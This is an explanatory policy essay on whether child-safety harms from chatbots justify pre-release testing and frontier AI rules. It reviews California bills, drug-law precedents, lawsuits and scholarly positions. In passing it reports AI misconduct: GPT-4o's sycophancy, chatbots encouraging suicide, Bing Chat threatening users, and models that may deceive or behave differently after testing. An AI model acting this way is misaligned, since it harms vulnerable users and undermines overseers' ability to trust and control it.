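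In 2026, SB 1119 brought back assessments before release, as well as audits. An operator's first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before it first offers a companion chatbot to the public, whichever is later, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the risk assessment must consider physical and financial harm to children, severe psychological harm, privacy intrusions and unlawful discrimination. They expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

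The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Evidently, few legislators objected in principle to making an AI company assess its product before anyone uses it. A company that runs a popular chatbot on a frontier model may now have to assess dangers to children under SB 1119 and catastrophic risks under SB 53.

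### Sulfanilamide, thalidomide and toys

American drug law offers better evidence that harm from one product can lead to a broad legal duty. In 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, since no federal law required a safety test. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

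An injury can justify a rule that covers more than that injury. After diethylene glycol in a medicine harmed patients, Congress could have simply banned the ingredient in medicines. Instead, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling any new drug. The requirement covered drugs not yet invented and dangers not yet observed.

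Thalidomide tested that duty in 1960, when an American company applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to clear it because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. There were few American cases, largely because Kelsey had kept the drug off the market, although doctors had given samples to some patients. The law she applied had been passed after a poisonous solvent killed people who drank it, but it also protected children in the womb from an entirely different kind of injury.

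Thalidomide then led to the 1962 amendments to the drug law, which required manufacturers to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the agency did not object in time. Requiring proof that a drug works was an odd response to thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry's prices and claims since 1959, and the news about thalidomide gave his stalled bill the support it needed. This history supports the political claim that harm to children can help pass a rule with a much wider purpose than preventing the same harm again.

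The rules for children's products are narrower. In 2007, companies recalled millions of toys because of lead paint and small magnets that children could swallow. The next year, the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act lowered the limits on lead and required outside laboratories to test products for children aged 12 and under before sale. Every new toy must be tested, but the laboratories check compliance with existing safety rules, so a toy can pass if it contains a danger that no rule covers. SB 1119's audits resemble this testing because an independent auditor checks compliance with a set of requirements.

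The drug precedent is more useful to supporters of frontier rules because drug law requires the manufacturer to show that a product is safe in general. But what it proves is limited, because when Congress moved from one dangerous drug to all new drugs, the type of product stayed the same and the person at risk was still the patient. Weapons capability fits this pattern fairly well, since it is another danger of a general-purpose model that children already use. Theft of the weights and loss of control inside the company fit poorly, because the drug laws were a response to harm to people who took the medicine.

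The scale of the sulfanilamide disaster also weakens the precedent. Congress acted only after one product had killed more than 100 people, which California would now count as a catastrophe because it exceeds SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Supporters of frontier rules want legislators to draw an equally broad lesson from much smaller events, before AI causes a disaster on that scale.

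### Whether the failures share a cause

Smaller events could support that lesson if they had the same cause as the feared catastrophe. Miller (2026), the director of the campaign group PauseAI UK, argues that they do. He begins with Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. Miller writes that nobody at the company wanted him to die and that AI companies have strong reasons to prevent such deaths, including lawsuits and damage to their reputations, yet chatbots still encourage suicide.

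Miller concludes that negligence is only part of the explanation. Developers train a model on vast amounts of data and find out afterwards what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Miller asks how developers who cannot reliably stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to kill himself could control a system more capable than any human. He wants companies to submit their frontier models to government researchers early enough for testing before release.

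A critic can reply that the companies did not try hard enough. But this also supports some kind of rule, since a company that neglects a danger it could fix is unlikely to keep voluntary promises about larger dangers. The two explanations favour different remedies. If developers cannot control their models, the state may need to test them and limit their release, whereas heavy penalties might be enough if developers are careless.

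Even supporters of child-safety laws disagree about this. Arguing for AB 1064, Common Sense Media and its allies called the harms "the direct result of design choices" by companies that deliberately simulate intimacy. On that account, the companies succeeded in training their chatbots to hold people's attention. Setzer's death would show that the companies pursued the wrong goal, not that they could not control what they had built.

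A 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model is a better example for Miller, because the company seems not to have wanted the result. OpenAI withdrew part of the update four days after release because it flattered users and validated their emotions in inappropriate ways. In a letter to AI companies that December, the Attorneys General (2025) explain how this can happen. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. People often prefer agreement, so the model can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong or in danger. The episode also shows that a developer can correct such a mistake quickly while it controls the only copy of the model.

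The argument applies best to loss of control, because in both cases training produces behaviour that the developer did not intend. But flattering a user is very different from evading a human operator. A more capable model might be easier to control because it understands its instructions better, or it might become better at hiding what it is doing. Miller says many researchers believe the problem is getting harder, but we cannot tell from Setzer's death whether they are right.

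If a developer uses similar training to make a model refuse requests about suicide and requests about nerve agents, a failure to refuse one kind is some evidence that the model may also fail to refuse the other. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people try to get the model to comply.

Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 100,000 conversations. If a million people a week each have one conversation about suicide, it will fail about ten times a week. If 100 people a year each ask once for help with a weapon, we should expect one failure in a thousand years. But someone who wants a weapon won't ask only once. If each of them makes 1,000 independent attempts, we should expect one failure a year. Suicides linked to chatbots can therefore show that a safeguard is unreliable, but not how likely a weapons disaster is.

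Theft of a model's weights has no such link to child safety, because thieves exploit weak security rather than anything the model learned in training. A company's carelessness about child safety might suggest that it is careless about security too, but a company that protects children badly can still have good security.

### The attorneys general's letter

On December 9, 2025, state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. HMP Global's *US state attorneys-general demand better AI safeguards* (2026) puts the number of signatories at 42. They were concerned about outputs they called sycophantic (seeking the user's approval above all else) or delusional (false or likely to mislead). The harms they listed included teenage suicides, poisonings, hospital admissions for psychosis, and the murder-suicide of a Connecticut man and his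 83-year-old mother. Their argument therefore already covered adults and people harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot.

The letter contained 16 requests, several of which resemble pre-deployment rules. The Attorneys General asked companies to:

- carry out "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before offering models to the public
- submit models to independent audits that state and federal regulators could review
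- let academics and civil-society groups evaluate systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval
- commit publicly to releasing safety test results before each rollout

They also wanted companies to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions and to protect employees who raised concerns. In some ways this goes further than the frontier laws. SB 53, for instance, does not require developers to let outside evaluators publish freely.

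The wording of the attorneys general's requests leaves some room for other dangers. Their request for audits is not limited to particular outputs, and they asked for the release of test results "including" those on sycophancy and delusion, which implies there would be others. An auditor with proper access to a model could also test its knowledge of weapons. But the attorneys general presented the whole list as a way to combat sycophantic and delusional outputs and protect the public, and the tests they specifically requested cover only those outputs. They did not mention biological weapons or the security of model weights.

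Their requests for tests also concern public release, so a developer could meet them and still lose control of a model it used only internally. They asked companies to be ready to recall dangerous products, but a recall would not help if a model's weights were stolen.

In the letter, which was not a regulation, the attorneys general asked for commitments by January 16, 2026, and warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking existing state laws on defective products, unfair practices and children's privacy. The letter is good evidence that officials from both parties will cite injuries to argue for testing before release. Extending the tests to catastrophic risks would take a separate decision.

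### Britain's permission to test for abuse images

In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce images of child sexual abuse. Making or possessing such an image is a crime in Britain, so a tester who got a model to produce one could face prosecution. Developers and child-protection groups therefore had difficulty checking a model's safeguards before abusers found a way past them.

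The harm came first here too, as abusers were already using AI to make such images. But authorised testers could examine a new model before anyone had misused it. Of the child-safety measures discussed so far, this one most resembles testing models for weapons capabilities, because testers deliberately try to produce the forbidden output.

The amendment permits tests for abuse images but does not require developers to arrange them, and it gives nobody a right to test whether models will help with biological weapons. It also does not address the security of model weights or loss of control. It is useful as a precedent for the principle that the state can authorise trusted people to attempt something dangerous so that developers can prevent others from doing it. Researchers who test models for help with weapons or cyberattacks may need similar legal protection.

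### Coalitions and polls

Weiss also makes a political argument. He told Transformer that concern about children had brought safety into a debate about AI that had previously been mainly about winning a race against China. A declaration on AI and children's safety, reported by The Daily Signal, gives this some support. Representatives of more than 50 organisations signed it, including people from the conservative Heritage Foundation and the left-of-center group Issue One. They called for regular independent audits and for companies to test future products extensively before release.

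A broad coalition signed the declaration, which asked for products to be "extensively tested with minors" and for child-development experts to take part. Such testing could reveal whether a chatbot manipulates a lonely 12-year-old, but it is not a way to assess a model's knowledge of pathogens. An organisation that signed the declaration has not endorsed SB 53 by doing so.

The same caution applies to opinion polls. Transformer reports that 90% of the American public want Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of the technology industry's growth, and that 78% of the British public want safety checks on AI products before companies make them available to children. The article doesn't name the pollsters or sponsors, or give the wording of the questions, which can greatly affect the answers. The American question, as summarised, sets protecting children against an industry's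 growth, and few people would probably choose the industry.

The British figure is more informative because it concerns checks before release rather than penalties afterwards. It suggests that most people would accept the principle behind Weiss's car seat, at least for products that children use. But respondents may not have considered whether a developer should test an unreleased model for weapons capability, or who should pay for the guards around its servers.

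## The case for regulating only demonstrated harm

People who agree that injuries to children cannot justify testing AI models for weapons risks still disagree about whether to regulate frontier AI. Defenders of the mismatch argument usually want frontier rules and look for a separate reason to pass them, such as the danger that the first case will be a catastrophe. Another camp concludes that without demonstrated harm, legislators should pass few such rules or none. Most of its members accept child-safety laws because those laws respond to documented injuries, but they object to restricting a company because of an injury that nobody has suffered.

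### Regulating use and leaving development alone

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI startups and stands to gain if they face fewer rules. Its 2025 podcast episode *Who Regulates AI?* argues that states should police harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, and leave rules about how developers build models to Congress. Under a use-based rule, someone who defrauds pensioners with a chatbot breaks the law just as they would with a telephone, but the company that trained the model has no duty to test it beforehand.

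Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, compares state regulation of AI to the regulation of cars. He says California can set speed limits and decide who gets a driver's licence, but would cause chaos across the country if it redesigned the engine. In his analogy, the engine includes training methods and any thresholds a model must meet before deployment. a16z adds that differing state laws would cost startups more than they could easily afford and give larger rivals an advantage. Frazier counted about 1,100 AI bills before state legislatures in 2025, though he thought the vast majority were narrow responses to local concerns.

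The car comparison supports federal rules over state ones, but not leaving development unregulated, since the federal government sets safety standards for car design. Someone persuaded by Frazier could still want Congress to pass its own version of SB 53. The complaint about startups is also weak against SB 53, which imposes its heaviest duties only on large developers.

Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, said in the interview *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that the firm does not want total deregulation. The interview appeared on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose network a16z had recently bought. Perault explained that a16z's funds last ten years, so a boom that collapsed after a year because of visible harms would reduce its returns. This gives the firm a reason to care about harms that would frighten customers away. It has less reason to pay for protection against a rare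 catastrophe, because its investors can lose only what they invested, while most of the loss would fall on other people.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, said nobody had pressed him to invite Perault. He disagreed with Perault about secret research. Labenz worries that companies will let AI systems do much of their research, train large models without testing them during training, and use those models internally with weaker safeguards than they apply to public releases. He thinks the results could be irreversible, so only prevention would help. A law against harmful use would do little to prevent them, because the developer may intend no harm and have no outside users.

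Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, raise a related objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that a model would probably develop a tendency to deceive people during training, and that its users would have little ability to detect it.

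They also dispute the claim that use-based rules are lighter. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments when they used AI in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. On their reading, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the ad. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, whereas the bill would have affected businesses across the economy.

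a16z would probably oppose HB 1709 too, since it also dislikes laws that create a lot of paperwork. Enforcing existing laws against fraud would be much cheaper, but it would leave out the internal research that worries Labenz. Nor does a government have to choose between use and development. Lawfare, in an article from the time of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, points out that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aircraft before it flies, while other rules cover who may fly it and how owners must maintain it.

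### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller argument against restricting AI development. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They also think most catastrophic risks are too uncertain to justify limits on what companies may build.

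Narayanan and Kapoor base part of their case on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and further measurement resolved the question. A 10% forecast of nuclear war within a decade is different, because no measurement can settle whether the war will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if, like the asteroid risk, it may turn out to be zero. They count catastrophic misalignment, a disaster caused by an AI system pursuing the wrong goal, as speculative.

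They doubt this disaster because they expect organisations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has handled smaller ones reliably. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

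Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar cases to count and no precise model. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If one forecaster gives a 1% annual chance of an event that would kill a million people, and another gives 0.001%, the expected loss is 10,000 lives a year on the first estimate and ten on the second. Depending on which estimate it used, a legislature could defend a very costly rule or hardly any rule.

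They therefore argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer resilience, or preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They would reject what they call nonproliferation, or using licences or bans on publishing model weights to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They say that too many organisations already know how to build capable models, and that criminals can ignore licensing rules.

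The resilience they favour includes measures that can be in place before anyone is injured, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistle-blowers and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. Much of SB 53 consists of duties like these. Their argument is therefore a good reason to oppose requiring a licence to train models, but a weak reason to oppose most of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, interprets them similarly. It says that their target is aggressive frontier laws, such as the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

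### What they changed in 2026

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson challenged this view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asking whether AI really is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. By their account, Thompson accepts that AI will change jobs slowly but thinks its dangerous capabilities emerge in ways that even developers cannot foresee. He suggests this could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

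In their reply, they call government action extraordinary to the extent that it responds to anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They say that precaution can sometimes be warranted. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild, and think it could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities.

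Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for a large organisation to change its procedures. They still prefer to strengthen the defences of potential targets. Companies and governments responded to early internet worms with better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest screening synthetic biology orders and tracking dangerous materials. They estimate that freely available models trail the best ones by only a few months, so restrictions on the leading companies would not delay misuse for long.

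This is more a clarification than a change of mind. In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor still listed the 2025 essay as foundational in *At a glance*, a guide to their own essays, and said they were expanding it into a book. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan repeated that the effects of AI would take decades, but called the most serious risks valid concerns.

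Narayanan and Kapoor's asteroid example also suggests a reply to their argument. Astronomers could settle the question because they had telescopes pointed at YR4. Capability tests can similarly provide evidence about AI's risks, so anyone who thinks those risks are uncertain but open to investigation has a reason to require tests. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that gather evidence, so they might accept a duty to test and publish the results, provided that the state could not use those results to block a release.

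Their point about cautious adoption works for a hospital that tries out an AI system on paperwork before using it with patients, but a developer can give an untested model wide access to its own computers. Some of the containment failures that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during internal testing. Resilience is also hard to put into practice, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. It needs new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, and they think the federal government is bad at all of these. For example, screening orders for dangerous genetic material can't protect people until someone funds it.

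Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI respond to the uncertainty differently, by advocating "radical optionality", which means that governments should acquire now the tools they may need in a crisis. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows much about the benefits and risks it will bring, and that a technology with such military significance will inevitably need some government oversight. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, presents the idea as a third way between regulating and not regulating. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which governments might use those tools to regulate. Someone who shares Narayanan's expectation of slow change would reject the first assumption, but might still want a government that can respond quickly if that expectation proves wrong.

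### Why drug approval may not work for AI

The drug laws that followed the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters are one of the better precedents for frontier AI rules, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* why those laws may be hard to copy. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company can go ahead. They find that several of the conditions that make this possible for drugs do not hold for frontier AI.

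| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators can identify the product | Each application concerns a particular molecule | Further training or new software can change what a model does, so nobody is sure when it becomes a new product |
| Tests can measure the risk | Doctors know many of the likely injuries, such as liver damage, and trials are large enough to estimate how often they occur | Nobody has a sample of catastrophes to study, and testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined |
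| Regulators can see the tests | Companies must register experimental drugs, and outside scientists help to design and analyse trials | Developers do much of their testing privately and document it inconsistently |
| Regulators can see development | Prescribers and insurers make it difficult to sell an unapproved drug | A developer may not announce a new model, although a large training run uses enough computing power for others to notice |
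| The number of companies is manageable | Developing a drug is expensive, and the companies are well known | High costs keep the field small for now, but cheaper training could bring in many more developers |

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and measuring risk the greatest obstacles. They warn that tests can be limited by the testers' imagination, citing financial stress tests before 2008 that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also note that a model could behave well in a test and differently after release.

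A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but someone may steal and use an unreleased AI model. A regulator that waited until release to examine the model might therefore be too late. This counts against copying the drug approval system, though it also suggests that the state may need to act before release.

Carpenter and Ezell stress that they have not shown that approval is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect and remove drugs already on sale, but review before sale came only in the 1930s. Regulators could likewise begin with registration and reporting for AI and learn from the results. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms might occur before regulators had learned enough, and that recovery might be difficult.

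Capabilities are also easier to measure than catastrophes. To study the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic, researchers can ask a hundred novices to attempt a laboratory task, half of them with a model's help, and compare the results. A regulator deciding whether to block a release would still have to guess how many people would use that help to attack someone. The measurement objection is therefore strong against a government veto, but none of the three state laws contains one.

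### Regulating the largest companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI developers based on their size and activities, to avoid the problem of defining the product. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. They compare this with banking, where a change in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

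Supporters of regulating only demonstrated harm think thresholds based on training compute are a poor guide to danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in the California bill that Newsom vetoed that month. Developers can also improve a model's performance by giving it more time to work on a question, which doesn't count toward a limit on training compute.

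A law that applied only after a model had shown dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties, and the public currently relies on developers to find them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use regulation partly to produce evidence of danger, by requiring large developers to report regularly on new capabilities and the tests they have run.

Such a law could also cover internal use and things that have little to do with any particular model, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a secret training method. The paper leaves open how strict the duties should be. They could range from disclosure, through independent audits and a chief risk officer, to the kind of constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

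A company might split into smaller ones to stay below the threshold, but courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned that smaller developers might eventually build dangerous models too. They have no good answer, but if it happens they recommend large investments in resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend.

SB 53 is a hybrid on their account because it combines a compute threshold with a company-size threshold, which is based on revenue. A laboratory that spent billions on research but sold almost nothing would therefore escape SB 53's heaviest duties, though a threshold based on research spending would cover it.

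### The conservative critique of "safetyism"

Some conservatives oppose precaution for political and cultural reasons. *Beyond Safetyism*, an August 2025 essay in *American Affairs*, associates President Biden's AI policy with what many of Donald Trump's supporters saw as excessive fear during the Covid pandemic. To those voters, warnings that AI may destroy humanity sound like another false alarm. The essay leaves open whether the warnings are reasonable, but argues that politicians struggle to act on abstract dangers unlike anything voters have experienced.

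One approach would start with harms that are already visible, such as cheating at school, false information and emotional dependence on chatbots. Many of these come from the way a chatbot talks to its users, so lawmakers can address them without limiting what the underlying model can do. The main proposal is to keep children away from AI tools unless a parent or teacher consents and supervises.

The American Affairs essay acknowledges that starting with child safety would do nothing about rogue models, biological weapons or cyberattacks. It agrees with the mismatch argument that child safety is a separate matter, but treats the separation as a reason to start there. The essay doesn't rule out frontier rules for good, and suggests that dealing with familiar harms could give lawmakers experience useful for larger ones later.

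The essay's political prediction has been weakened by California, which enacted SB 53 the month after the essay appeared, and by New York and Illinois, which followed. None of them needed a catastrophe first. Congress may still be harder to persuade. The author also praises the United States for keeping nuclear technology under tight control during its arms race with the Soviet Union. That example supports precaution, because the government decided who could build a bomb before any private company had caused a nuclear explosion.

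Waiting to regulate can prolong serious harm. Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) observes that American regulation has nearly always come after the damage. Doctors had identified black lung disease in coal miners by the mid-19th century, but the federal government did not regulate the coal dust that causes it until 1969. That delay of about a century shows that proof of injury does not guarantee prompt action.

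### How developers' positions moved in 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at first wanted to begin with transparency. According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, he reasoned that laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act would produce evidence that lawmakers could use to justify stricter rules later. The article criticises this as too modest a response to his own warnings of catastrophe. By about June, according to the Los Angeles Times, he was asking for "more serious and binding regulation" like that for cars, aircraft and drugs, with agencies such as the FAA as models. This brought him closer to approval regulation and the difficulties with it that Carpenter and Ezell describe.

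OpenAI's position moved less steadily. In June it published a blueprint for the democratic governance of AI, and in September it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported. But in October its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that he favoured "lighter touch" regulation and that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. These positions can be compatible, since mandatory national rules may still be light.

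In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

These statements make it harder to argue that AI companies can't accept frontier rules, but they don't show that the rules would work. The Los Angeles Times suspects that AI companies welcome regulation only if they have designed it, and a16z has long warned that large companies can use costly rules to hold back smaller competitors.

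The federal government has already restricted frontier models without a new law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart would replace such ad hoc intervention with a new expert agency that could require safety testing. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not want an agency that could block releases, but they too are concerned about officials bypassing normal lawmaking. If Congress passes no frontier AI rules, companies may still face sudden restrictions before any harm has occurred, with fewer chances to challenge them.

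## What counts as evidence of a harm that has not happened

People who want to regulate only demonstrated harm generally accept the chatbot laws, because children have been hurt. When Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, neither of the two best-known lawsuits had produced a finding that a chatbot caused a death. Lawmakers knew the children had died but acted while the cause was still in dispute. With catastrophic risk, nobody knows whether the injury will happen at all, and people disagree about what could justify a rule in the meantime.

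### What the chatbot lawsuits had proved

Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024 (Garcia v. Character Technologies). She alleged that the company failed to protect her son from a chatbot relationship that drew him away from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he wrote about self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). She testified to Congress in September 2025, a month before SB 243 became law. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* reports her saying that the platform had no way to alert an adult when a teenager was spending too long on it.

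In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* quotes a court filing that describes "a mediated settlement in principle", which still needed court approval. The parties did not disclose the terms. Settlements usually don't decide who was right, so the case will probably never show whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

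Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, in Raine v. OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was a defective product, that the company put profit ahead of children's safety, and that it failed to warn parents of known dangers. OpenAI answered in November, after SB 243 had passed. It denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's suicide and blamed his "misuse" of the product, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company pointed out that its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm, and claimed that Raine had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11, years before he started using it. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI programmed it to work.

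The chat logs can show what ChatGPT told Raine, but not whether he would have lived if it had answered differently. In many injury cases, though, a plaintiff has to show only that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if there were other causes.

A growing number of lawsuits doesn't prove that chatbots raise the risk of suicide either. Of the million or more people who talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts each week, some would die even if the chatbot did them no harm. To find out whether the risk is higher, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

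The newer lawsuits add allegations more than proof. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The suits therefore do not represent eight independent investigations. In April 2026, a federal judge let a suit over the Connecticut murder-suicide continue alongside a related case in state court. The ruling addressed whether the two cases overlapped and left open whether ChatGPT caused the deaths (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

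Lawmakers still had good reason to pass SB 243, because referring suicidal users to a crisis line is a small burden and would be worth doing even if chatbots caused only a few deaths. But if disputed causation was enough for SB 243, opponents of frontier rules can't reasonably demand proven causation for SB 53. They can still reply that the deaths did happen, even if their cause is disputed, while the catastrophe is only predicted and may never occur.

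### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early may adopt rules that do nothing or cause harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report is the second edition of a scientific review that governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and it makes no policy recommendations. Narayanan was an adviser and Kapoor was one of the writers, so people who disagree about frontier rules can work from much the same evidence.

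How much evidence a rule needs depends partly on its cost. Suppose a rule costs C dollars a year and would prevent a fraction r of catastrophes, each causing a loss of L dollars. The rule is worth its cost if the annual probability of a catastrophe is greater than C/(r × L).

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a rule would prevent one in ten of them. If the rule is a reporting duty that costs $50 million a year, it is worthwhile if the annual probability of the catastrophe exceeds 0.5%. If the rule is a ban on releasing certain models, and it costs $5 billion a year in lost benefits, the probability would have to exceed 50%. Evidence that justifies the reporting duty may therefore be far too weak to justify the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows the probability to within a factor of ten, or even a hundred. That uncertainty is a serious problem for the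 ban, but less so for a cheap rule that would also help people estimate the probability.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill, and said regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. That year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers made firm commitments. As first steps, they proposed a taxonomy of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to different conditions.

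Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from being collected. Outsiders often depend on developers to learn what their models do, and developers choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Lawmakers who want evidence of danger before they require disclosure may wait indefinitely if developers keep much of that evidence to themselves.

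Casper and colleagues also argue that the published evidence is skewed. Researchers study what they can easily measure, so they find openly racist answers more readily than subtle bias. There is also more evidence for dangers that have precedents. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and engineers neglected warnings about the tenth flight partly because of that record. This is an example of the first-case argument, that a disaster may be the first proof of a danger.

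They add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. They also point out that five of the 17 researchers who wrote the 2024 article had ties, which the article did not disclose, to companies that AI rules might affect. Readers should know about these ties, but the ties don't show that the article's argument is wrong.

The reply is most useful for its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider weak evidence a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, outside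 risk assessments, whistleblower protections, and documents describing a developer's security and shutdown procedures.

SB 53 consists largely of process regulation in this sense, while a power to block a release would be substantive. But process regulation can also be expensive. A law requiring developers to protect model weights against foreign intelligence services would regulate how they work, and complying could be very expensive. The list avoids this problem because developers would only be asked to describe their security.

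Another weakness of documentation is that developers may avoid producing it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opponent may use the document in court. A reporting duty could also make developers more selective about which dangers they look for. Casper and colleagues would counter this by using outside assessors and letting courts compare different developers' documents.

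After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of frontier AI policy. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), takes no position on any bill, but it argues that evidence can include historical comparisons, computer simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harm. Bommasani and colleagues note that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode.

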